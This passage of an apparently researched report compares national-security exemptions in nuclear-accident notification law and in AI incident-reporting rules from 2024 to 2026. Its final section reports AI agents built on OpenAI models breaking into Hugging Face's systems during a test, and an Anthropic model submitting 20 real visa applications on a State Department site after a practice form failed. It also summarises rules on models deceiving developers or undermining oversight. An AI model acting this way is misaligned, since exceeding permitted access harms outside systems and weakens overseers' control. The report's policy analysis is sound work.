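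Russia had better arguments. If the device drew its power from decaying radioisotopes, as Rosatom's statement suggested, it fell outside the list. But *U.S. Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion* (Bugos, 2019) reports that an American official, Thomas DiNanno, told the United Nations in October that the explosion was "the result of a nuclear reaction" while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the seabed. If so, the engine was probably a reactor, which the list does cover.

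The ministry's remark about background levels also partly made the argument that nothing significant could reach another country. As far as anyone outside Russia can tell, this is probably right. Radiation rose briefly in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Bellona (2019) reported that Norway was analysing a small amount of radioactive iodine found in the air in its far north, but the amount was harmless and nobody established a link to the explosion. Russia's position would have been hard to attack if it had relied on the significance threshold alone, but it instead denied that the treaty covers military facilities at all.

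### Notices and delays

The table includes the Yekaterinburg fire because it nearly became a weapons accident. "Not met" means that, as far as is publicly known, no significant release threatened another state.

| Accident | Source of hazard | Release | Was notice mandatory? | Who was told, when and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-219, 1986 | Two reactors, about 30 warheads | Slow leakage feared at great depth | No; convention not yet in force, and pledge threshold not met | United States, about a day, message from Gorbachev; also the IAEA |
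| Komsomolets, 1989 | One reactor, two warheads | Feared; small leaks at the wreck later | Doubtful; reactor listed, warheads only under the pledge | Britain, about 17 hours, and Norway, about 18, messages from Gorbachev; IAEA the next morning |
| Tomsk-7, 1993 | Military reprocessing plant | Measured near the plant | Source listed, threshold not met | IAEA, about a day, from the nuclear ministry |
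| Tireless, 2000 | Reactor coolant leak | None reported outside the vessel | Source listed, threshold not met | Spain, through diplomats; delay unclear |
| Kursk, 2000 | Two reactors | None found | Source listed, threshold not met | Norway, 55 hours, through its embassy and after asking; IAEA heard from Norway |
| Yekaterinburg, 2011 | Two reactors, probably warheads | None found | Doubtful while the fire burned | Norway learned from the media, then asked Moscow |
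| WIPP, 2014 | Defence waste | Traces measured near the site | Source listed, threshold not met | The public, the next day; no known notice abroad |
| Losharik, 2019 | One reactor | None reported | Source listed, threshold apparently not met | The public, nearly a day; notice to Norway disputed |
| Nyonoksa, 2019 | Missile engine, type disputed | Measured locally | Disputed source, threshold probably not met | IAEA, after it asked; no notice to Norway |

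### Why the pledges remain untested

None of these nine accidents clearly met the treaty's threshold, so none is a clear breach of Article 1. That conclusion is a little generous to the governments, because the threshold depends on what was likely while the accident was happening. Clean water samples a week later don't show whether a release was likely while a submarine burned. A government that waits until it is sure there is no danger will usually turn out not to have owed a notice, but only by luck. This matters most for Komsomolets and Yekaterinburg, although the Soviet Union did give late notice of the Komsomolets accident.

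The threshold would be hard to meet even with a much wider release. In autumn 2017, instruments across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and European scientists traced it to the southern Urals, most likely to the Mayak plant. Russia denied that Mayak was the source. The plant does both civilian and military work, and the ruthenium may well have come from the civilian side. The release crossed borders, but the doses in the countries that measured it were too low to affect anyone's health, so Russia could have admitted the release and still argued that it had no "radiological safety significance" there.

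A real test of the pledges would require an accident like a warhead fire or a dropped bomb that scattered plutonium near a border. No such accident has become public since 1986 in any of the five countries. K-219 and Komsomolets sank to the seabed with their warheads, and any plutonium that leaks will mostly settle into the nearby mud. The fire on Yekaterinburg came closest. It did not reach any warheads, but if there were missiles on board and it had reached them, the wind could have carried plutonium towards Norway or Finland. For most of a day, nobody outside Russia had an official account of what was burning.

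Similar near misses have also happened outside Russia. In February 2009, a British and a French submarine, both of a class that carries nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic. The public learned what had happened from a newspaper nearly two weeks later. Neither submarine leaked, and neither government had promised to notify anyone of an accident without a leak.

So nobody can say whether the five governments have kept their pledges. In thirty years none has voluntarily reported a damaged warhead. That would be strong evidence against them if there had been damaged warheads to report, but there is no public evidence of any that threatened a neighbour. The best evidence in the pledges' favour is Gorbachev's two notices, which both concerned vessels with warheads on board. But Gorbachev was an unusually open leader and sent them within three years of Chernobyl, and by July 1989 his government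 was denying a submarine fire.

Russia's answer about Nyonoksa has made the Soviet promise about "all nuclear accidents" more important than it was in 1986. If the convention covered only peaceful facilities, as the ministry claimed, notification of accidents with naval reactors and military reprocessing plants would be voluntary, and the promise would be the neighbours' only assurance. Russia is not reported to have mentioned it in its reply to the IAEA.

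### Attacks on safeguarded sites in Iran

The Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 reversed the usual combination: the cause was military, but the facilities were under IAEA safeguards, the inspections that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Israel began bombing on 13 June, and on 22 June the United States hit the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iranian regulators told the IAEA that the sites had been struck and that radiation outside them had not risen. The agency passed this on to other governments, although it believed there was contamination inside Natanz. These were fuel-cycle facilities on any reading of Article 1, and Iran is a party, so a release that threatened a neighbour would probably have required notice. Australia's expert in 1986 had understood "accident" to include sabotage and terrorism, but it is less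 clear that the word includes an air raid. The duty would have fallen on Iran, since the treaty assigns it to the state whose facility leaks. Israel and the United States knew the targets and timing in advance but had no duty under Article 1 to warn anyone downwind. In the months after the strikes, Iran did not tell the agency where its highly enriched uranium was, but that failure concerned its safeguards obligations, which are separate from the duty to warn of a release.

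## Later treaties, court rulings and the general duty to warn

In 2019 Russia told the IAEA that the Early Notification Convention covers only peaceful facilities. This was wrong about that treaty but broadly right about some later ones. Two nuclear safety conventions of the 1990s explicitly exclude military activity, and in 2005 the European Court of Justice read the same exclusion into a treaty that did not state one. Other instruments kept military accidents within the duty to warn and protected secrets by narrower means.

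### The safety conventions of the 1990s

The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) applies to "any land-based civil nuclear power plant" and to the stores of radioactive material on the same site. It is mainly about preventing accidents. Governments report at least every three years on how they regulate their plants, and they question one another at review meetings. Article 16, the provision closest to early warning, requires a government to give nearby states the information they need to plan for an emergency that is likely to affect them. A country next to a foreign naval base has no claim to such information under the convention, because it covers only civil plants.

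The American government explained the limit when it sent the treaty to the Senate. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995), civilian power plants pose the greatest safety risk because of the energy and radioactive material they contain. The American expert had given a similar reason in 1986 for leaving out weapons. The State Department's reason explains why the convention omits civilian enrichment and reprocessing plants, and it would explain omitting small naval reactors. But it doesn't explain why the convention covers only civil reactors, because Russia was still running three large plutonium production reactors in Siberia when the convention opened for signature.

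Secrecy does not fully explain the convention's scope exemption either, because Article 27 separately preserves each party's right under its own law to protect information relating to national security. A defence ministry with a reactor covered by the treaty could have relied on that article to withhold such information.

The 1997 Joint Convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste has a more flexible rule. As the IAEA Bulletin explained, it covers material from military programmes only if the owner has permanently transferred the material to an exclusively civilian programme or the government declares that the convention applies to it. This opt-in suits waste better than it would suit submarines, because waste outlives the programme that produced it and often ends up with a civilian agency. The preamble urges governments to manage the excluded military waste in line with the convention's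 objectives but does not require them to.

If a waste tank like the one that exploded at Mayak threatened a neighbouring country today, Russia would have to give notice under the 1986 Early Notification Convention. But it would not have to report under the Joint Convention on how safely it stored the waste, unless it had declared the tank or handed it to a civilian programme.

Both conventions are also modest evidence against Russia's reading of the older treaty. A later treaty cannot settle what an earlier one means, but governments negotiating at the same agency wrote "civil" or "military" when they wanted to exclude armed forces.

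### The Jason reactor

The European Court of Justice had to interpret the 1957 treaty that created the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which has no explicit military exemption. The treaty sets common rules on nuclear supply, safeguards and health. Its Article 37 requires member states to send the European Commission general data on any plan to dispose of radioactive waste, so that the Commission can judge whether the plan might contaminate another member state.

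From 1962 to 1996 Britain's defence ministry ran a small 10-kilowatt reactor called Jason at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich. The navy used it to train staff and do research for its nuclear submarines. When the ministry dismantled the reactor, Britain declined to send the Commission the waste data on the grounds that the Euratom treaty does not apply to military activities. The defence secretary repeated this position in Hansard (2001).

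The Commission sued. According to a summary by InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the Commission's main argument was that protecting the public from radiation is a single objective and has to cover every source of danger, including military ones. Britain, with French support, answered that the treaty covers only civil uses.

Advocate General Leendert Geelhoed, who advised the judges, proposed a middle course. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he said governments must hand over data on decommissioned military reactors unless doing so would compromise "the essential interests of national security". Under this proposal, the court would have created a content exemption because the treaty had none.

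The judges usually follow such advice, but on 12 April 2005 they dismissed the Commission's case. They noted that the Euratom treaty's preamble refers to peace and to the peaceful development of atomic energy, but their main reason was that the treaty has no exceptions for national defence. The European Economic Community treaty, which the same governments signed on the same day, does have such exceptions. The Court inferred that governments would not have brought their nuclear forces under Euratom without similar protection, and that military activities must therefore be outside it altogether.

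The missing exception supports Geelhoed's conclusion about as well as the Court's. The drafters may never have meant to include military reactors, or they may have included them and left the courts to handle secrets. Under the Court's reasoning, leaving a secrecy clause out of a reporting duty can remove the armed forces from that duty completely, even though the omission looks like the stricter option.

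A government could try the same argument on the Early Notification Convention, which also does not let states withhold military secrets. It should fail because several negotiators in 1986 said openly that their treaty covered military reactors, whereas the Court was inferring what the 1957 drafters intended.

### The emergency plan for Tireless

The Commission tried again over the repair of the British submarine Tireless at Gibraltar, this time in a dispute about emergency information for the public. A 1989 Euratom directive required governments to tell people in advance what to do in a radiological emergency if one was likely to affect them.

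*TJCE* (Verdú Baeza, 2006), a commentary on the judgment, describes how Britain prepared for the repair. The navy reclassified the harbour as suitable for reactor work only after the submarine had moored. British rules then called for a protection zone with a ten-kilometre radius. Most of the people within that distance lived in Spain, where no emergency arrangements for the repair applied. Spain's nuclear regulator reported in September 2000 that it did not know the reactor's exact characteristics and that even its power was confidential.

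Environmental groups on both sides of the border complained to the Commission. Britain replied that Euratom law did not apply to a warship, and that in any case Gibraltar had an emergency plan, which people could read in the public library. Verdú Baeza writes that Gibraltar has no "public library" as such, and did not find the plan in either of the two libraries open to the public.

Geelhoed, again advising the Court, considered whether this case differed from Jason. Data on military waste might let a specialist work out something about the reactor that produced it, but the 1989 directive required only basic facts about radiation, the planned emergency measures and how people should behave. Posting a copy of the existing plan to the residents of Gibraltar would have been enough, and could hardly have endangered British defence. Even so, Geelhoed concluded that the Jason judgment left no room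 for the distinction, because the Court had excluded military activity from the whole Euratom treaty and a directive cannot apply more widely than the treaty article it is based on. Agence Europe's *Advocate General Geelhoed regrets people were not informed about nuclear submarine* (2005) reported his regret at this outcome.

On 9 March 2006 the Court dismissed the case for the same reasons. It added that protecting people from military uses of nuclear energy remained vitally important, and that governments might be able to legislate under the separate European Community treaty. They do not seem to have done so. The 2013 directive that replaced the 1989 one rests on the same Euratom article, so it presumably has the same gap.

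Spain usually joins European cases that touch on Gibraltar, but it stayed out of this one, and its government had earlier refused a request from the region of Andalusia to sue Britain. Verdú Baeza thinks Spain's absence kept the question of what Britain owed to people in Spain out of the argument. France took part on Britain's side.

The ruling probably also affects accident warnings. In 1987 Euratom's members adopted their own rules for exchanging information early in a radiological emergency. The list of facilities in those rules closely follows the one in the 1986 Early Notification Convention, and both begin with any nuclear reactor, wherever located. But the European rules rest on the Euratom article that the Court has held inapplicable to military activity, so they seem to exclude naval reactors, which the Convention covers. France, the only Euratom member with nuclear-powered submarines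 since Britain left in 2020, must still notify its neighbours under the Convention.

Both judgments show the drawback of a scope exemption. Geelhoed had identified information that would have helped residents and revealed nothing about the submarine, but once the Court had put the whole activity outside the treaty, it had no reason to ask whether disclosure would do harm.

### The International Law Commission's articles

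The International Law Commission worked on the law of cross-border harm for more than two decades and in 2001 completed a set of articles on preventing it. Pemmaraju, who steered the work as special rapporteur, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the UN General Assembly "took note" of the articles, which is less than adopting them. They are not a treaty, but they are useful as evidence of what international law already requires and as a model for new rules.

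The articles apply to any lawful activity that risks causing significant physical harm across a border. The International Law Commission (2001) decided against listing the activities covered, because a list would leave things out, new technology would soon make it obsolete, and the danger also depends on how and where an activity is carried out. Under the commentary, the articles include activities that are very unlikely to cause harm but could cause grave harm, a description that fits the transport of nuclear warheads well. The commentary also makes the flag state responsible for a ship passing through another country's waters, so Britain would be responsible for a British submarine passing through Spanish waters.

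Article 17 requires the state where an emergency arises to notify the states likely to be affected "without delay and by the most expeditious means", and to give them all the relevant information it has. Under the security exception in Article 14, a state may withhold data vital to its national security, but it must co-operate in good faith and provide as much information as the circumstances allow. The International Law Commission explained that this information includes a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the harm that might follow.

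The exception may not apply to emergencies at all. The commentary describes it as a narrow exception to the three articles on notice of planned activities, routine exchange of information and informing the public, and doesn't mention Article 17, which covers emergencies. The wording of Article 14 is more general and could include emergency data, and a court would probably not make a government disclose a warhead's design after a fire on the lorry carrying it. On either reading, the government still has to report the fire. This is close to France's accord with West Germany twenty years earlier, but adds a duty of good faith.

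The articles also help a neighbour that has not been notified. Under Article 11, a state with reasonable grounds to fear serious harm from an activity may ask the other government to reconsider whether it owes a notification. If that government refuses, it must explain why in writing. This procedure concerns continuing risks and is too slow for an accident. Norway could still have used something like it to ask about the ageing submarines across its border, but the Early Notification Convention has no equivalent.

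### The International Health Regulations

Governments have also accepted a duty to warn that has no military exemption in its text. In 2005, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the International Health Regulations, which replaced rules that by then required reports of only three diseases. The new regulations define disease as any condition that could seriously harm people, whatever its source. This includes the effects of a chemical leak or a radioactive release.

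A health ministry that learns of an unusual event asks four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. WHO must pass the notice to the IAEA if it concerns radiation. WHO may also act on reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them. The government then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

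This threshold is lower than the Early Notification Convention's, because an event can be serious and unusual without threatening any other country. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat until its last years. The health rules of the time did not list anthrax. Under the 2005 regulations, the Soviet government would have had to report the outbreak, which was clearly serious and unusual. A warhead accident like the one at Palomares would probably qualify too, because it would be unusual and could well lead other countries to restrict food imports.

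The United States accepted the regulations in December 2006 and attached several statements. In one, it stated that it understood the regulations to require governments to report potential international emergencies whether the release of biological, chemical or radioactive material was natural, accidental or deliberate. This position contrasts with its refusal, twenty years earlier, to make reports of weapons accidents mandatory.

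Another statement concerned the armed forces, but it applied only to Article 9, which requires governments to report "as far as practicable" certain health risks they discover outside their own territory. The United States said it would not regard a report as practicable if reporting would undermine its forces' ability to operate effectively. The statement could excuse the United States from reporting an accident abroad, but not one at a base in New Mexico. If the accident happened abroad, the host country would have its own duty to report it, if it knew.

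The lack of an exemption does not ensure that governments comply. WHO cannot punish a government that reports late, and many doctors and officials thought China had done so at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States' withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026, and it is doubtful whether the regulations still bind it. Still, nearly every government, including all five nuclear-weapon states, accepted a reporting duty that made no distinction between civilian and military sources.

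### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan cover nuclear weapons accidents separately, in the Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons, which they signed in New Delhi on 21 February 2007. Each country must notify the other immediately if an accident with its own nuclear weapons risks starting a nuclear war or causing radioactive fallout with harmful consequences for both countries. The risk of nuclear war was also the concern of the 1971 US-Soviet agreement. The fallout threshold comes from the Early Notification Convention.

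The agreement thus requires two rivals, India and Pakistan, to give each other the kind of notice that the 1986 treaty left voluntary. The notices go over the existing hotlines between the two foreign ministries and between the armies' directors of military operations. A government that receives information may not give it to a third country without consent, unless the environment or public health and safety is at stake. This exception makes the channel useful to people downwind, because Pakistan could warn the residents of Lahore without asking India first.

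The agreement runs for five years at a time. The two governments extended it in 2012 and 2017. It is unclear whether they extended it again in 2022, because there seems to have been no prominent announcement.

Neither India nor Pakistan is known to have used the agreement. It was nearly tested on 9 March 2022, when India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed about 120 kilometres inside Pakistan. India acknowledged the launch two days later, after the Pakistani army had announced it, and Pakistan complained that India had not used the hot line. The missile carried no warhead and India treats that type as conventional, so the agreement probably did not apply. But a missile from a nuclear-armed neighbour can be misread if it is not explained, and two days was a long time to wait for an explanation.

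During four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, rumours spread that Indian strikes had caused a radiation leak at a Pakistani nuclear site. The IAEA said there had been no leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan. The two countries' directors of military operations used their hotline to arrange the ceasefire, so at least that channel works in a crisis.

The table shows what each instrument would require if a fire broke open a warhead and plutonium was likely to reach a neighbouring country in harmful amounts.

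| Instrument | Protection for military activity | Duty to warn after the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | Scope exemption, with a content exemption for what remains | None |
| Joint Convention, 1997 | Scope exemption, unless the government opts in | None |
| Euratom health rules, as the Court read them in 2005 and 2006 | Scope exemption | None |
| International Law Commission's articles, 2001 | Content exemption | Immediate notice to affected states, though the articles are not a treaty |
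| International Health Regulations, 2005 | None in the text | Notice to WHO within 24 hours of the assessment |
| India-Pakistan agreement, 2007 | Separate channel | Immediate notice to the other government |

### Corfu Channel and the customary duty to warn

A government that is not bound by any of these rules may still have a duty to warn under customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. The leading case concerned weapons. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. According to The Spectator (1949), the explosions killed 44 sailors and injured 42. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice, which held Albania responsible on 9 April 1949 by eleven votes to five.

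The judges found that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and that Albania should therefore have told shipping about the minefield and warned the approaching warships. They did not find that Albania had laid the mines itself. Britain had invoked a 1907 convention on naval mines, but it applied only in wartime, and the Court relied instead on general principles. The extract in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016) lists three: "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war", the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

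Several features of the judgment make it a good precedent for military accidents. Albania's duty to warn came from its knowledge of the danger, regardless of who was to blame. The position of a minefield is a military secret in the ordinary sense, and the crews Albania should have warned were on foreign warships, but the Court treated neither fact as an excuse. The duty applied even though the treaty on the subject did not cover the case.

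The Court confirmed the point on 27 June 1986, less than four weeks before the experts met in Vienna to draft the Early Notification Convention. The United States had secretly mined Nicaraguan ports, and the Court held by fourteen votes to one that it had breached customary law by failing to reveal the mines' existence and location.

Later cases extended the principle to pollution, though less directly. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court said that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. It did not exempt military activities. In a 2010 dispute over a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, it linked the duty to prevent harm with a duty to notify, but the two countries also had a treaty requiring notice. Dasgupta and Gupta (2025), in *Duty to Notify an Impending Disaster on Earth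 and in Outer Space*, treat the duty to notify as well established for the state where the danger arises, but only emerging for other states that know of it. The CIA's silence about Kyshtym would fall under the emerging duty.

The closest nuclear example is Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval satellite with a reactor on board, which broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris. Canada complained that the Soviet Union had given no warning of the re-entry and had been slow to answer questions. It based its claim on the treaty on damage from space objects and, as Dasgupta and Gupta point out, on a general duty to prevent and reduce harm. The Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars in 1981 without admitting liability, which left the legal question open.

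The best argument against a customary duty comes from the negotiations of 1986. Customary law depends on what states do and what they believe the law requires. In Vienna, governments argued about weapons accidents for four weeks and then left notice of them voluntary, which is hard to explain if everyone believed the duty already existed. A specific rule also normally takes precedence over a general one, so the voluntary rule for weapons accidents would normally prevail over a general duty to warn. Norway's complaints about Russian submarines also count against a customary duty, since its officials appealed to regional agreements and good neighbourliness rather than to Corfu Channel.

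This argument is weaker than it seems. Article 3 permits governments to give notice, but it doesn't authorise them to keep silent about a danger they know is imminent. A government can also reject detailed treaty obligations, as the United States did, without claiming a right to leave its neighbours unwarned of a plutonium release. The Court has twice enforced a duty to warn about a military hazard, and secrecy did not excuse the failure to warn in either case.

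Customary law therefore probably does require a warning in the clearest case, where a government knows that an accident with one of its weapons is about to expose people in another country to serious harm. The government would owe this warning only to the states in danger, not to the IAEA or the world at large, and could meet the duty by describing the danger and how to avoid it. The duty would not cover a damaged warhead that had leaked nothing, or most of the submarine accidents since 1986.

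Enforcing the duty to warn would be slow at best. In December 1949 the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947 for the damage to its ships and the sailors killed and injured. Britain received nothing until 1996.

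## National-security exemptions in AI incident rules, 2024 to 2026

The Early Notification Convention and the customary duty to warn both bind governments. Most AI incident rules bind companies, because companies build the most capable systems, and the reports go to a domestic regulator. A national-security exemption can therefore free a military from reporting its own accidents, and can also free a company from reporting incidents that occurred when a military used its product.

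Legislators have usually put national-security exemptions in an article on scope or in a definition, and rarely in the reporting clause. The effect of these exemptions depends on what the law counts as an incident.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two main reporting duties. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

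The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Article 73 will have little practical effect until the rules on high-risk systems apply. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone those rules to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

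Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". A private contractor running a targeting system for an army is therefore as exempt as the army. The same paragraph protects member states' powers over national security. According to the Act's preamble, the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and international law is a more suitable framework for AI used in lethal force. These reasons concern who should make the rules, so they would apply even to an accident that involved no secrets.

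The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. According to the preamble, the provider of a system sold for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, but the military use remains outside it. Suppose an army and a port operator buy the same AI-controlled crane, and the army's crane kills someone while loading munitions. The Act would require the port operator to tell the provider about such a death, but would not require the army to. If the provider found out anyway, it might still have to report the death under Article 73.

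The same law gives police forces a content exemption, which is narrower than the scope exemption it gives armies. A force that uses a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the provider and the authorities, but it may leave out "sensitive operational data". France and West Germany gave military secrets the same kind of protection in 1981.

Article 2(3)'s effect on developers of general-purpose models is less clear. Its sentence about military purposes refers to AI *systems*, while Article 55 regulates the *models* underneath them. A company that sells the same model to the public and to a defence ministry still has a developer's duty to report. If the model caused a death while running on the ministry's network, the company could argue that the incident involved an exempt system, and the AI Office could answer that the model was not exempt. No court has ruled on this. The member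 states' reserved powers over national security would probably help the company, at least if the customer were a European government.

The first hard case under Article 55 was a civilian one. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack came from agents built on two of its models, which had acted unexpectedly during an internal test (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI notified the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

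It is doubtful whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and that the Commission's guidance counting cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents is not binding. However, a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI signed in 2025 sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. As with radioactive releases, a high reporting threshold can mean that an incident need not be reported, even when no exemption applies.

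### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it. The treaty requires governments to manage the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It contains no duty to report incidents. The closest provision, Article 25, provides for the parties to exchange relevant information on such risks "as appropriate".

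Paragraph 4 of Article 3 excludes defence entirely: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Under paragraph 2, a party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", though a government may still choose to cover an intelligence agency. Paragraph 2 adds an understanding that exempt activities will respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law.

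The two paragraphs can produce odd results. A government could use Article 25 to tell its neighbours that its security service's facial-recognition system had failed. If the same system failed while its army was using it, the treaty would not apply, though the government could still tell them outside the treaty.

### California, New York and Illinois

American states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (those trained with the largest amounts of computing power) to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

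The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

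The exemption is in the definition of catastrophic risk, which normally means a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" and has no separate exception for the military or national security. The exclusion covers civilian departments as well as the Pentagon, but only for lawful activity.

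The exemption also affects only two of the four kinds of incident, those that depend on catastrophic risk. If a model escaped control during a lawful military exercise and injured a bystander, the incident would still count as a loss of control causing injury, and the model's developer would have to report it to California. But the developer might never learn what happened on a classified network, and federal secrecy law would prevent it from passing classified details to a state office. The army would not have to report the incident, because the duty falls on developers and the US Constitution sharply limits what a state can demand of the federal government.

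SB 53 also exempts companies' reports from California's public records law and requires the emergency office to weigh risks to national security before sharing them with other parts of government. Developers may redact their published safety policies to protect national security. California therefore combined a partial scope exemption with confidential handling of the reports.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027 and shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Fischer and Presta write that both use essentially the same definition of an incident as California, so the exclusion for lawful federal activity presumably works the same way. They also conclude that no known case of an AI agent breaking out of its limits has clearly met that definition. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a study by the British research institute GovAI, reports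 that California officials said the same about the Hugging Face breach. The state exemptions have therefore not yet applied to any known case.

### The federal process of autumn 2026

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report when their AI agents break out. In autumn 2026 the White House began to build a reporting system without such a law. On 29 September the president and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 4 October Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, a task force with no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

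The task force's first case came from Anthropic. The company had told a model in testing to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and, in May and August, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported this episode and others to the government, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. Its leaders told "all SI companies" that they would not tolerate "delayed notification," among other things, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

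That demand has no deadline in hours, no published definition of an incident and no legal penalty. Companies may still comply, because the federal government is a large customer of most of them and can put pressure on the rest.

Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. The charter gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. The task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and one of its vice chairs, to design the process companies will use to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. According to a White House account of the meeting, nobody discussed new laws or rules.

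A day later, three agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Their document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, 2026), covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The ninth practice is to notify the government, and Hoefer writes that the document sets up channels for sharing information with all three agencies.

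Under the practices, a control incident happens when an agent does something significant and "uninstructed" that breaches the limits its operator set on the task or undermines human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, which excludes an agent following malicious instructions hidden in a web page. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the organisation, and it need not be confined to computers. The document's examples include unauthorised financial transactions and an agent moving physical machinery without permission. The practices also define a near-miss as an event that fell short of a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

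This definition is much wider than California's. It appears to cover the visa applications, although they hurt nobody. It also has no exception for national security, which is easier to leave out of a nonbinding document.

Later meetings mostly added to the accord and left the reporting route to Michael. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to describe AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). At the time, the US law that supports sharing information about cyberattacks was due to expire in December, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. On 3 December the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the accord, including hiring external safety auditors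 by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

Federal reporting could eventually replace state reporting. SB 53 lets California's emergency office accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. That standard need not require any report to California. If the office accepted Michael's system, companies could meet their state duty by reporting only to the federal government. The voluntary practices would probably not qualify as they stand, since they impose no duty.

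### Whether the government's own incidents count

In the nuclear negotiations, governments argued about whether the armed forces should have to release information they held, whereas in the American AI process the security establishment is due to receive it. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force, a Pentagon official is designing the reporting route, and the NSA, part of the Defense Department, is one of three agencies offering to take reports. NIST is the most clearly civilian of the three. But according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), staff at NIST's AI centre, which co-wrote the practices, were reporting informally to a White House office by early November, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

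Nothing published in the autumn of 2026 clearly obliges the military or the intelligence agencies to report their own AI incidents. The task force addressed its demand to companies. The three agencies wrote their practices to help "the frontier SI industry", chiefly organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and added that the practices may also apply to those who deploy them. The practices could therefore cover a military laboratory that tests agents. But they are voluntary, so a laboratory that ignored them would break no rule, and outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it.

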